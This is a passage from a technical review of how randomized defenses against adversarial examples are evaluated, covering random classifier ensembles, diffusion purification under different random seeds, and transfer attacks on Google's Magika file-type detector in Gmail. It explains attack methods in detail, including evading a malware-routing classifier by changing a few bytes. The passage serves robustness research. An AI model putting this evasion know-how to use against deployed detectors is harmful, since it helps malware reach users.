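### Why averaging the loss was not enough

Pinot and colleagues attacked the ensemble directly instead of reusing adversarial examples. Because it had only two networks, they could compute the average over the random choice exactly. Even with an exact average, EOT overestimated the ensemble's robustness because the attack maximized the wrong quantity.

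Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the problem using linear classifiers with two classes. Let $q_i$ be the probability of picking classifier $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ its weight vector, and $y$ the correct label, either +1 or −1. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -y\sum_i q_i\,\lambda_i\,\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the wrong label. Each PGD step therefore follows a blend of the classifiers' directions, as if it were attacking an averaged classifier that isn't in the ensemble.

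In the 120-degree example, an attack that starts from the unperturbed input gives A and B equal weight at every step. It moves along the line halfway between their two directions, reaches 0.5 on each, and fools neither. The evaluator would report 100% accuracy, although an attack on A alone would reduce it to 50%. If the two directions are exactly opposite, the gradients cancel and the attack doesn't move.

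A second weakness is that the weight $\lambda_i$ grows as a classifier becomes more wrong, so the attack pushes hardest on classifiers it has already fooled. That can raise the expected loss without causing any new mistakes. Consistent with this, ten random restarts made the attack on the ResNet-20 ensemble slightly less effective, leaving 63.0% accuracy instead of 61.1%. Restarts select the perturbation with the highest expected loss, which need not be the one that fools the networks most often.

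Zhang and colleagues fixed the loss by averaging the networks' probabilities for the correct class and then taking the logarithm, so the attack gains little from further attacking a network that already misclassifies the input. This reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 37.4%, below that of the single adversarially trained network. Zhang and colleagues say the original attack averaged raw class scores, while Dbouk and Shanbhag say it averaged losses. The difference probably matters little, because Dbouk and Shanbhag tried both and got nearly the same results.

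### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack is called ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". It handles the members one at a time and checks the ensemble's accuracy instead of its loss. For linear classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and order the members by how likely the ensemble is to pick them.
2. For the next member, find the direction of the shortest path to its decision boundary.
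3. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, if the budget allows it, and rescale the result to the full budget.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy, then move on to the next member.

Neural networks are not linear, so ARC approximates each one by a linear function around the current image. It then takes a limited step and repeats the process, 20 times in the CIFAR-10 tests.

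Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for ensembles of two-class linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that lowers accuracy if one exists. PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee. The proof does not extend to neural networks, and the perturbation ARC finds may not be the most damaging one.

In the 90-degree example, ARC first fools A by using the whole budget along A's direction. It then adds enough of B's direction to fool B, and after rescaling, the perturbation reaches 0.84 on B but only 0.54 on A. One pass therefore ends at 50% accuracy, although the diagonal perturbation would give 0%. PGD on the expected loss finds the diagonal immediately. At 120 degrees, however, ARC finds the correct 50% while PGD gives 100%, so an evaluator should run both.

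The table shows Dbouk and Shanbhag's results for ensembles built with boosted adversarial training. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Main network, PGD | Main network, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
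| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

ARC lowered the ensembles' accuracy by 14 to 20 points, and Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are less robust than the main network alone. Their main comparison exaggerates this a little because it attacks the single network with PGD and the ensemble with ARC. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble is 5 points worse in that comparison but less than 2 points worse when ARC attacks both. They also ran tests that limited the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each pixel. Across all eight tests, when ARC attacked both, the ensemble did 1 to 6 points worse in seven and 3 points better in one. The large gains measured with the original attack disappeared in all eight.

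### What reused examples could have shown

An evaluator could have caught this overestimate by reusing examples from both networks. For each image, the evaluator would use the main network's adversarial example if it fools that network, and the partner's example otherwise.

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 test, PGD fooled the main network on 54.34% of images and the partner on all of them. The ensemble picked the main network about 90% of the time. When the main network is wrong, the ensemble can be right at most 10% of the time. When only the partner is wrong, it can be right at most 90% of the time. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

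$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 54.34\% \approx 46.5\%.$$

This bound is almost 15 points below the 61.1% from the direct attack, and it requires no attack on the ensemble.

The original results of Pinot and colleagues raise a similar doubt. They reported 55% accuracy under attack for the ensemble. But if their main network had the 42% accuracy that they reported for adversarial training alone, the ensemble could not exceed 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6% on examples made on the main network, even if the partner classified all of them correctly.

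The same warning sign appears in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, where examples made on the main network reduced accuracy to 54.6% and the original direct attack reduced it only to 60.7%. Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise found that attacking only the main network worked better than PGD on the expected loss when the ensemble used that network at least 80% of the time. Reusing examples was enough to show that the direct attack was weak, but it still overestimated robustness by 17 points compared with Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack, because examples made on one network rarely fool both.

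### Low transfer as a training goal

In boosted adversarial training, only one of the two networks learns to resist the other's adversarial examples. Other methods, such as DVERGE, reduce transfer in every direction. DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. It was designed for ensembles that combine their members' outputs, but Dbouk and Shanbhag used three DVERGE networks in an ensemble that picks one at random.

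Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made on the other networks, but none of those made on itself. An evaluator who reused examples from one network would therefore measure an average accuracy of about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% across the three. PGD on the expected loss reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%.

The average accuracy of 14.9% means that ARC fooled all three networks with a single perturbation on at least 55% of images, even though examples made on one network almost never fooled another. Accuracy on an image is at least one third if any of the three networks classifies it correctly, so at most about 45% of images can have a network that is still right.

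The two-classifier example suggests why. If the classifiers' directions are all at right angles and fooling each one takes a component of $t$ along its direction, a perturbation of length 1 can fool up to $1/t^2$ of them at once. That is two classifiers when $t$ = 0.6 and a hundred when $t$ = 0.1. An attacker often needs much less than the full budget to fool a network that isn't robust, and so can divide the budget among the members. Low transfer therefore probably helps little unless each member is also fairly robust.

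### When a random ensemble does help

The 120-degree example is the defenders' best argument, because neither classifier has any robustness alone and the random ensemble has 50%. For an ensemble of two, the condition for a gain is simple. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the members' robust accuracies, with $R_1 \ge R_2$, and let $s$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with one perturbation. If the ensemble picks the more robust member with probability $q \ge 1/2$, its gain over that member alone is

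$$(1-q)\,\big(s - (R_1 - R_2)\big).$$

The ensemble helps only if $s$ is larger than the difference in robustness between its members. This is difficult to achieve with boosted adversarial training, which pairs a robust network with one that has almost no robustness. Two equally robust members are a better choice, because any inputs on which the attacker can't fool both are then a gain.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested this kind of ensemble. They trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately, each with about 62% robust accuracy under a limit on total perturbation length. Robustness rose with the number of networks even under ARC, but eight networks gained less than 3 points. The improvement is probably real but small for the work of training eight networks.

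In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the same researchers extended the theory by deriving necessary and sufficient conditions for random ensembles to help. They also proposed a training method, BARRE, which produced robust ensembles in their experiments, but they acknowledge a considerable gap between the theoretical limits and the robustness they achieved. Pinot and colleagues had left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides can randomize. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Meunier and colleagues proved in 2021 that one exists in a closely related game. That result supports randomization in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular ensemble is robust.

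There seems to be little published work on such ensembles since 2025. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) continues research on classifier randomization and ensembles. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* makes a broader proposal, defining genuine robustness as what remains when the attack and the test use the same random draw and attributing the rest to gradient masking. By this definition, genuine robustness in the 120-degree example would be zero, because each classifier is easy to fool alone. But no attack chosen before the draw can lower accuracy below 50%, so gradient masking can't explain that accuracy.

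That 50% assumes the attacker has only one try. With ten tries and a new random choice each time, the chance that the ensemble answers correctly every time is only 0.1%. In boosted adversarial training, if the ensemble picks the partner 10% of the time, an example made on the partner has at least a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

A majority vote avoids this problem and can also be more accurate. Suppose three classifiers have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with the same budget and threshold as before. A perturbation can fool at most one of them, so a classifier chosen at random is right at least two thirds of the time, while a vote is always right. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves more generally that a vote over enough fixed draws of a random classifier gives a deterministic classifier with closely related robustness. The protection here comes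 from the differences between the members. Choosing one at random mainly saves computation, since each query runs one network instead of three.

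## Diffusion purification and attacks made under another random seed

In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to each incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines all the noise, so each seed turns the defense into a different deterministic model. Adversarial examples made under one seed rarely work under another, even though the networks stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether this is real protection or a failure of the attacks.

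### How purification works

The best-known version, DiffPure, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z,$$

where $\bar\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. On CIFAR-10, this typically changes a pixel by about 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1, roughly five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, usually 100. In the standard version, called DDPM, each of these steps also adds a little fresh noise. A variant called DDIM removes the noise deterministically, so only the initial noise is random.

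More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image. Nie and colleagues expected the noise to obscure the perturbation, and they proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases.

### From 70.64% to about 46%

Nie and colleagues reported that diffusion purification had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 89.02% accuracy on clean images. The best adversarially trained network they compared it with, of the same architecture and trained without extra data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. They attacked 512 images using AutoAttack with 20 draws per step.

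The weak point was the gradient, which an attack has to compute back through every denoising step. The memory this takes grows with the number of steps, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. The computed gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes almost no error.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, took gradients from a shortened purification process. PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, while PGD with adjoint gradients left it at 74.38%. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left it at 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024) objects that the shortened process doesn't give the full gradient. It also describes gradient checkpointing, which gives the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of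 storing them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, by Yuezhang and Wei, quotes ADBM's result for DiffPure as 45.83%, about one point below Lee and Kim's figure.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested DiffPure and a version with a smaller DDPM. It also tested an attacker who knows the noise in advance. The table lists the differences between the evaluations.

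| Evaluation | Model | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | PGD, 20 steps × 10 draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 48.93% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 20 steps × 10 draws | 47.27% |
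| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 41.02% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM, presumably | Noise known to the attacker | 16.8% |

The fall from 70.64% to about 46% came from better attacks under the same threat model. The 16.8% that Yuezhang and Wei quote from Liu and colleagues comes from an attacker with more information and, apparently, from the smaller model, so it does not continue that decline. The fair comparison is with the 41.02% and 47.27% that the smaller model kept when the attacker did not know the noise.

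### Did Lee and Kim reuse adversarial examples?

Lee and Kim describe their method as a way to approximate gradients, but in effect it reuses adversarial examples across related models. Their shortened purification process removes the same total amount of noise as the full defense in fewer steps, for example five instead of 100. PGD uses only a model's gradients, so if all the gradients come from the shortened process, PGD is attacking a related model, and the finished images are then reused to test the full defense. Croce and colleagues did the same when they attacked a five-step version of Wu's defense.

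Using five denoising steps instead of 100 cut the denoising computation for each gradient by a factor of 20. Memory was the tighter limit, because 40 GB allowed gradients through only 20 steps.

The examples transferred well and succeeded far more often than the direct attack with adjoint gradients, which shows that the direct attack was flawed. Using more denoising steps in the attack raised its success rate only slightly, and sometimes lowered it at a higher noise level. Lee and Kim also tested defenses that repeat the cycle of adding and removing noise. The best attack used two cycles against a three-cycle defense and three against a five-cycle defense. They suggest that a shorter process reduces the randomness in the gradient, which would explain why a simpler related model can be a better source of adversarial examples.

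Examples also transferred between DDPM and DDIM. The table shows robust accuracy at the standard noise level.

| Defense | Examples made on DDPM | Examples made on DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 44.77% | 46.68% |
| DDIM | 40.51% | 37.15% |

Using the wrong version weakened the attack by only two to three points. In all these tests, the attack averaged over 20 draws at every step, so the examples did not depend on the noise from any one seed. This is probably why the number of steps and the type of denoising mattered so little.

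The same results cast doubt on an early argument for random denoising. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a version with deterministic denoising kept 39.86% accuracy, 31 points below the random version, and they attributed the gap to the missing randomness. In Lee and Kim's tests, the gap between DDPM and DDIM was less than eight points. Poor gradients probably caused most of the original gap.

Later defenses still rely on the shortened process. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses it in all its experiments because Lee and Kim found it more effective than the adjoint method. But Lee and Kim recommended it only when there isn't enough memory to compute the full gradient. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) also uses it, and sensibly checks whether the result depends on the number of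 denoising steps in the attack.

### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise values the defense would use in the test. With DDIM, the initial noise determines the rest of the defense, and the defense lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. With DDPM, which also adds noise during denoising, the defense kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew both.

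Liu and colleagues also mapped how the loss changes around an image. With purification, the loss rose steeply in the direction that the known-noise attack found, but only moderately along the path of an EOT attack. With adversarial training, it stayed fairly flat in every direction. They concluded that purification resists attacks mainly through its randomness and removes perturbations only weakly.

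### One seed for the attack, another for the test

Yuezhang and Wei ran the most direct test of transfer between seeds. They made adversarial examples under one fixed seed and tested them under another. For comparison, they ran PGD with new noise at every step, EOT with 15 draws per step, and an attack that used the same seed as the test.

The CIFAR-10 tests used the first 1,000 test images, a budget of 8/255 and full gradients through a DDPM purifier. These attacks took ten days on one graphics processor. Yuezhang and Wei could not feasibly use full gradients on ImageNet, so they used BPDA there, with 200 images and a budget of 4/255.

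| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Made under one seed, tested under another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| New noise at every step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT, 15 draws per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same seed for attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed raised accuracy from 23.7% to 77.4%. On ImageNet, examples made under another seed barely lowered accuracy. As with random image transformations, an attack that used a new random draw at every step worked better than one that kept a single draw.

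The noise has far more influence on the purified image than the perturbation does. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image under different seeds, the changes to the image had a correlation of 0.22. When they kept the seed and varied the perturbation, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the seed accounted for about 170 times as much of the variation in the output as the perturbation did. An attack made under one seed is therefore fitted to a purified image that the classifier never receives under another seed.

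Purification also moved images further from their clean originals, increasing the typical distance from 1.08 to 3.64, which contradicts the idea that it brings them back towards the originals. With the seed fixed, however, purification drew different perturbed versions of an image closer together. It shrank random perturbations to 23% of their size, so a budget of 8/255 acted on the classifier like one of about 1.8/255. Yuezhang and Wei used the classifier's sensitivity to perturbations of that size to predict 26% to 28% accuracy under the same-seed attack, close to the measured 23.7%. For DDIM, they predicted 10% to 11% and measured 10.9%. This is good evidence that purification gives some protection even without randomness.

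### Why the EOT figure is probably too high

The EOT attack by Yuezhang and Wei seems to have left much of its budget unused. Each of its 40 steps moved a pixel by one thirtieth of the budget. Even if every step went the same way, a pixel would move by only 1.33 times the budget. If 60% of the steps went one way and 40% the other, it would move by a fifth of that, or about 0.27 of the budget. This affects the same-seed attack much less, because its gradients don't change with the noise.

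The perturbation sizes support this. A perturbation that uses the whole budget at every pixel has a length of about 1.74, and random noise within the budget has a length of about 1.00. The perturbations from PGD averaged 1.08, and those from EOT averaged 1.19. If the attack started from random noise, as PGD usually does, a large part of the final perturbation was probably still that noise.

Liu and colleagues set the attack's step size to a quarter of the perturbation budget. Their smaller DDPM is nearly the same defense, with the same kind of diffusion model and classifier and 85.94% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was 47.27% after only 20 steps with 10 draws each, and 41.02% after the longer attack. In their evaluation, accuracy is about 24 points higher when the noise is secret than when it is known (41.0% and 16.8%), compared with about 36 points in Yuezhang and Wei's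 (59.3% and 23.7%).

The ImageNet figures are even less reliable, because BPDA is a poor attack on purification. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under their own attack. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 38.71% under their attack, compared with 59.0% under Yuezhang and Wei's BPDA attack with EOT. The two ImageNet results used different models and images, but the 20-point gap suggests that BPDA missed many adversarial examples.

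### The spherical-cap model

Yuezhang and Wei explain the results with a geometric model. They assume that, for a fixed seed, each image has a critical direction, and the classifier makes an error once a perturbation goes far enough in that direction. In the model, movement at right angles to this direction has no effect. If all perturbations have the same length, those that cause an error form a cap on a sphere, centered on the critical direction.

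Suppose that causing an error requires moving the input by 0.15 of the budget along the critical direction. A full-budget perturbation with a correlation of 0.08 with that direction moves the input by only 0.08 of the budget along it and fails, while one with a correlation of 0.17 succeeds.

Yuezhang and Wei measured roughly these correlations. Perturbations made under two different seeds had an average correlation of 0.08, and EOT perturbations had an average correlation of 0.17 with those made under a fixed seed. The second figure is twice the first, though they call it only marginally higher. In a space of 3,072 pixel values, two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.02. According to the model, going from 0.08 to 0.17 can decide whether an attack works, and measured accuracy was 18 points lower under EOT.

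To test the model, Yuezhang and Wei gradually turned perturbations from random directions towards the critical one, using 1,000 images and the CIFAR-10 classifier alone. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way, which fits a cap with a fairly sharp edge. When they did the same with the purified model and a fixed seed, accuracy fell smoothly as the correlation with the critical direction rose towards 1. Perturbations from real attacks did more damage than these artificial ones at the same correlation, so correlation with one direction does not fully explain the damage. Apart from the same-seed attack, none of the real attacks had a correlation much above 0.2, so it is unclear how much damage a better-aligned one would do.

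The model also shows how much a better attack could gain. Suppose the perturbations for any two seeds have correlation $\rho$, and the attacker averages those for $n$ seeds and rescales the result to full length. Its correlation with the perturbation for a new seed is

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

| Seeds averaged | Correlation with a new seed, for $\rho$ = 0.082 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
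| 6 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 0.29 |

The EOT attack did only as well as an average over six seeds, although it used 15 new draws at each of its 40 steps. It seems the attack could be improved a lot, but no perturbation can have an average correlation above $\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.29, across all seeds. If an image needs 0.15 of the budget along its critical direction, a good attack should fool the defense under most seeds, but if it needs 0.5, an attacker who doesn't know the seed will usually fail, however good the gradients are. The limit would be higher if leftover random noise lowered the measured $\rho$.

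### Is EOT a transfer attack?

Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack between draws. Sitawarin and colleagues had already pointed out that this is true of any attack on a random defense whose draw is secret. EOT's objective still suits the evaluation, because EOT raises the expected loss on a new draw and robust accuracy is also an average over new draws. EOT can still fall short if it uses too few draws, if its steps are too small, or if the loss is a poor substitute for the error rate.

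Yuezhang and Wei say that EOT attacks an average of the model's outputs, while the test uses a single output. Their argument moves the average inside the loss, which they acknowledge is not exact for the usual loss function. They also compare EOT with the best perturbation for the test seed. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't compute that perturbation, and it would usually be a bad choice under other seeds. A low correlation with it therefore doesn't prove that EOT is weak.

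They attribute the accuracy above 23.7% that remains under secret seeds to gradient masking. For that to be right, there must be perturbations that work under most seeds but that gradient-based attacks fail to find. The same-seed attack shows only that each seed has its own successful perturbation.

To see the difference, let $a_r(\delta)$ be 1 if the defense classifies the image correctly under seed $r$ and perturbation $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. Take any allowed perturbation $\delta'$. For every seed, the worst perturbation leaves accuracy no higher than $\delta'$ does:

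$$\min_\delta a_r(\delta) \le a_r(\delta').$$

Averaging both sides over the seeds gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\min_\delta a_r(\delta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_r\big[a_r(\delta')\big].$$

This holds for every $\delta'$, including the one that makes the right side smallest, so

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\min_\delta a_r(\delta)\big] \le \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_r\big[a_r(\delta)\big].$$

On the left, the attacker knows the seed and can choose a different perturbation for each one. On the right, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the seed is drawn, as in the usual definition of robust accuracy for a random defense. The attacker who knows the seed is therefore stronger, and the two accuracies can differ even if both attacks are perfect.

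Accuracy can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the seed. Suppose that a hundred equally likely seeds have critical directions at right angles to each other, and that causing an error takes a perturbation with at least half the budget along the direction for the seed in use. An attacker who knows the seed always succeeds, so accuracy is 0%. As with the ensembles, a single perturbation can reach half the budget along at most 1/0.5² = 4 of these directions. Accuracy with a secret seed is therefore at least 96%, even without gradient masking.

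In the real measurements, the gap between known and secret seeds comes partly from protection of this kind and partly from the weakness of the attacks on secret seeds. The published results don't show how much is due to each. For the smaller DDPM, robust accuracy with secret seeds is at most about 41%. The 16.8% for known seeds also comes from an attack, so the true value could be lower, and 16.8% is therefore not a lower bound on robust accuracy with secret seeds.

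Liu and colleagues propose building on the same randomness by making the attack gradients vary more. Their first reason is that noisier gradients force the attacker to average over more draws, though this only increases the computation the attack needs. Their second is that the average gradient may also point further from the best direction for any single draw, which could be real protection. A stronger EOT attack, repeated with more draws until accuracy stops falling, would help separate these effects.

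How much this protection helps in practice depends on whether the seeds stay secret. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could learn the noise from the seed or the state of the random-number generator. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets a new draw of the noise each time.

### Why fixed seeds looked robust in 2023

Lucas and colleagues had attacked fixed-seed versions of DiffPure in 2023 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with the same seed for every prediction, 83% with two alternating seeds, and 88% with either three alternating seeds or fully random noise. Since a single seed kept about three quarters of the robustness, they concluded that most of it comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

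Their one-seed test used the same noise for the attack and the evaluation, as did the same-seed test by Yuezhang and Wei. But accuracy was 67% in one study and 23.7% in the other.

A weak attack probably explains much of this. The 88% is almost as high as DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack on the random version had little effect. It is also far above the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues reported under AutoAttack. Lucas and colleagues used only AutoAttack's version of PGD and don't mention averaging over draws. They ran each defense's published code, so their gradients presumably came from the adjoint method, whereas Yuezhang and Wei computed full gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against an attack that used the adjoint method.

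The two studies may also have fixed different noise. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise added at the start and called it the only random part of DiffPure, but DiffPure also adds noise while it removes the initial noise. Yuezhang and Wei fixed the noise in both stages. If the later noise still varied between runs in the study by Lucas and colleagues, their attacker knew only part of the randomness. Liu and colleagues found that a DDPM purifier keeps much of its robustness in this case.

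Lucas and colleagues also compared fixed and random versions of two other defenses. For JEM, the two versions were almost equally robust. For randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, the difference disappeared once the vote included about five copies. A single seed seems to influence the prediction much less in these defenses than in DiffPure, so attacks are less likely to fail when the seed changes.

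The increase from 67% with one seed to 88% with three is too large to be mostly real protection. If the perturbations for any two seeds have a correlation of 0.08, as in Yuezhang and Wei's measurements, the average of three such perturbations, rescaled to full length, has a correlation of 0.62 with each of them. Three seeds should therefore protect only images that need more than about 0.62 of the budget along their critical directions. PGD on the alternating version takes its gradient from a different seed at each step, which may have hindered it, much as switching between architectures hindered plain PGD in the tests by Boytsov and colleagues. An attack that averages the gradients of all three seeds at every step would settle whether the increase is mostly real protection, but it would take three times the computation.

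## A malware detector retrained with a new random seed

The defenses described so far make new random choices every time the model runs. A defender can instead randomize once, during training, by publishing one model and deploying another trained with a different seed. The deployed model is deterministic, but attackers don't know its weights, so they have to make their adversarial examples on other models.

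Milad Nasr, Yanick Fratantonio and eight colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested this defense on a part of Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025. Adversarial examples made on one retrained model worked far less often than a direct attack. Most of this protection disappeared when the attack used many retrained models together.

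### The file-type router

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail therefore looks for known malware first, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specializes in that type. One tool that identifies file types is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. It reads 1,536 bytes of each file and, at the time of the study, could recognize 113 types. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed for it.

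Gmail used the same weights that Google had published, so anyone could attack the production model directly. Nasr and colleagues ran their tests with Gmail's permission and report that their attacks no longer work there.

The test set had 1,130 files, ten of each type. An attack succeeded if Magika misidentified the file, even if the rest of the pipeline would have caught it. Nasr and colleagues measured the size of an attack by the number of bytes changed, mainly to compare defenses. This number takes the place of the perturbation budget, but it is a looser limit than the one that keeps an altered image looking unchanged to a person. Malware only has to keep working, so an attacker could change more bytes if necessary.

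The direct attack needed fewer than three changed bytes for over half of the files, and ten for nearly all of them. When the altered files also had to remain valid, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success on seven common file types.

### One retrained sibling

For the transfer tests, the researchers collected 20 million files from sources similar to those behind Magika and trained substitute models on them. The substitutes used Magika's design but different random starting weights and a different order of training files. With ten bytes changed, examples made on one substitute fooled another model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack on the target. The drop may be larger than 55 points, because the paper also reports that the direct attack reached 90% with only five bytes.

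In most of the earlier cases, the source and target differed in more than their weights. For example, random resizing moves the pixels, and a front end adds a component. Here both models have the same architecture and take the same bytes as input, so the seed must account for most of the loss. The training data could account for some of it, since the attacker's data is similar but not identical to the defender's.

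Retraining with a new seed still reduces transfer less than switching to a different kind of detector. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that malware altered to evade one detector generally doesn't evade another, and that transfer is much less common for malware than for images. Detectors that share an architecture and a training method seem to keep a good deal of transfer even when all their weights differ.

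Researchers have studied siblings of this type since at least 2016, when *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* measured transfer between two copies of Inception-v3 with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. It suggests that attacks that are better at fooling the source may transfer less well, which would fit the overfitting seen with random resizing. Transfer rates from different papers are not always comparable, because this paper counts only examples that fooled the source. On this measure, the 35% in the Magika test would become 39% if the attack fooled the source 90% of the time and every example that transferred had also fooled the source.

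Because the secret model's weights are fixed, submitting the same file again gives the same answer, so the attacker can't succeed by resubmitting it, as they could against a defense that randomizes every query. But an example that works once will keep working until the defender replaces the model. The attacker can also try several different alterations, which Nasr and colleagues mention as a way around the defense. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 73% of the time, though attempts on the same file are probably not independent.

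### Why several siblings make a better source

Nasr and colleagues next attacked several substitute models at once by following the gradient of the models' average loss. As they added models, the success rate rose toward that of the direct attack, and the attack needed fewer changed bytes to reach either 50% or 90% success. With only a few models, it still needed many more changed bytes than the direct attack.

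Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, explain why adding models helps. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The attacker would like to maximize the average loss over this whole distribution, $L_P$, but can only compute the average over $N$ trained models, $L_E$. Let $\delta^*$ be the best change for $L_P$ and $\hat\delta$ the best change for $L_E$. The attacker's shortfall is

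$$L_P(\delta^*) - L_P(\hat\delta) = \big[L_P(\delta^*) - L_E(\delta^*)\big] + \big[L_E(\delta^*) - L_E(\hat\delta)\big] + \big[L_E(\hat\delta) - L_P(\hat\delta)\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\delta$ maximizes $L_E$. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between the two averages over all allowed changes, so

$$L_P(\delta^*) - L_P(\hat\delta) \le 2\max_\delta \big|L_P(\delta) - L_E(\delta)\big|.$$

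With one model, the two averages can be far apart, and the attack may rely on a weakness that only this model has. With many models, exploiting a weakness in just one of them raises the average loss only slightly, so the attack tends to rely on weaknesses that most training runs share. One term in Yao and colleagues' bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving that term takes four times as many models.

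EOT does the same thing with a defense's random draws. An attack can use a new resizing pattern at every step because generating one takes almost no work, but a new training seed requires a whole training run, so the attacker trains a limited set of models and reuses them at every step. A fixed set can give misleading results if it is unrepresentative, as the 21 resizing patterns were. Sibling models trained with random seeds are a fair sample if the defender trains the secret model in the same way. Yao and colleagues point out that models used together in an attack may not be independent, but this is less of a problem when only the seeds differ.

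### What one sibling leaves open

Suppose that, for a given file and number of changed bytes, the best single alteration would fool a share $V$ of all possible training runs. An attacker makes an alteration on $N$ siblings, and the evaluator then tests it on a new one. If the attack finds the best alteration for its $N$ sources, then on average over the choice of seeds

$$\text{success on a new sibling} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \text{success on the sources}.$$

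The left side holds because no alteration can do better than $V$ on a model not used in the attack. The right side holds because the alteration that achieves $V$ would fool a share $V$ of the source models on average, and the attacker's choice does at least as well on them. With $N = 1$, this is the inequality between secret and known seeds in diffusion purification.

The left side also holds for imperfect attacks, but the right side may not, since a weak attack can fail on its own sources. In the Magika test with one sibling, the attack succeeded 35% of the time on the target, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. The average of $V$ over the files was therefore at least 35% and could have been 90% or more. An evaluator who tested only one sibling might have reported that the model still identified about 65% of the files correctly. The results with many siblings indicate that the true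 share was much lower, perhaps close to the 10% still identified correctly under the direct attack.

The 35% has a margin of error of about 3 points because it comes from a sample of 1,130 files. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which testing more files wouldn't reduce. To measure that variation, the evaluator has to repeat the test with other source and target models.

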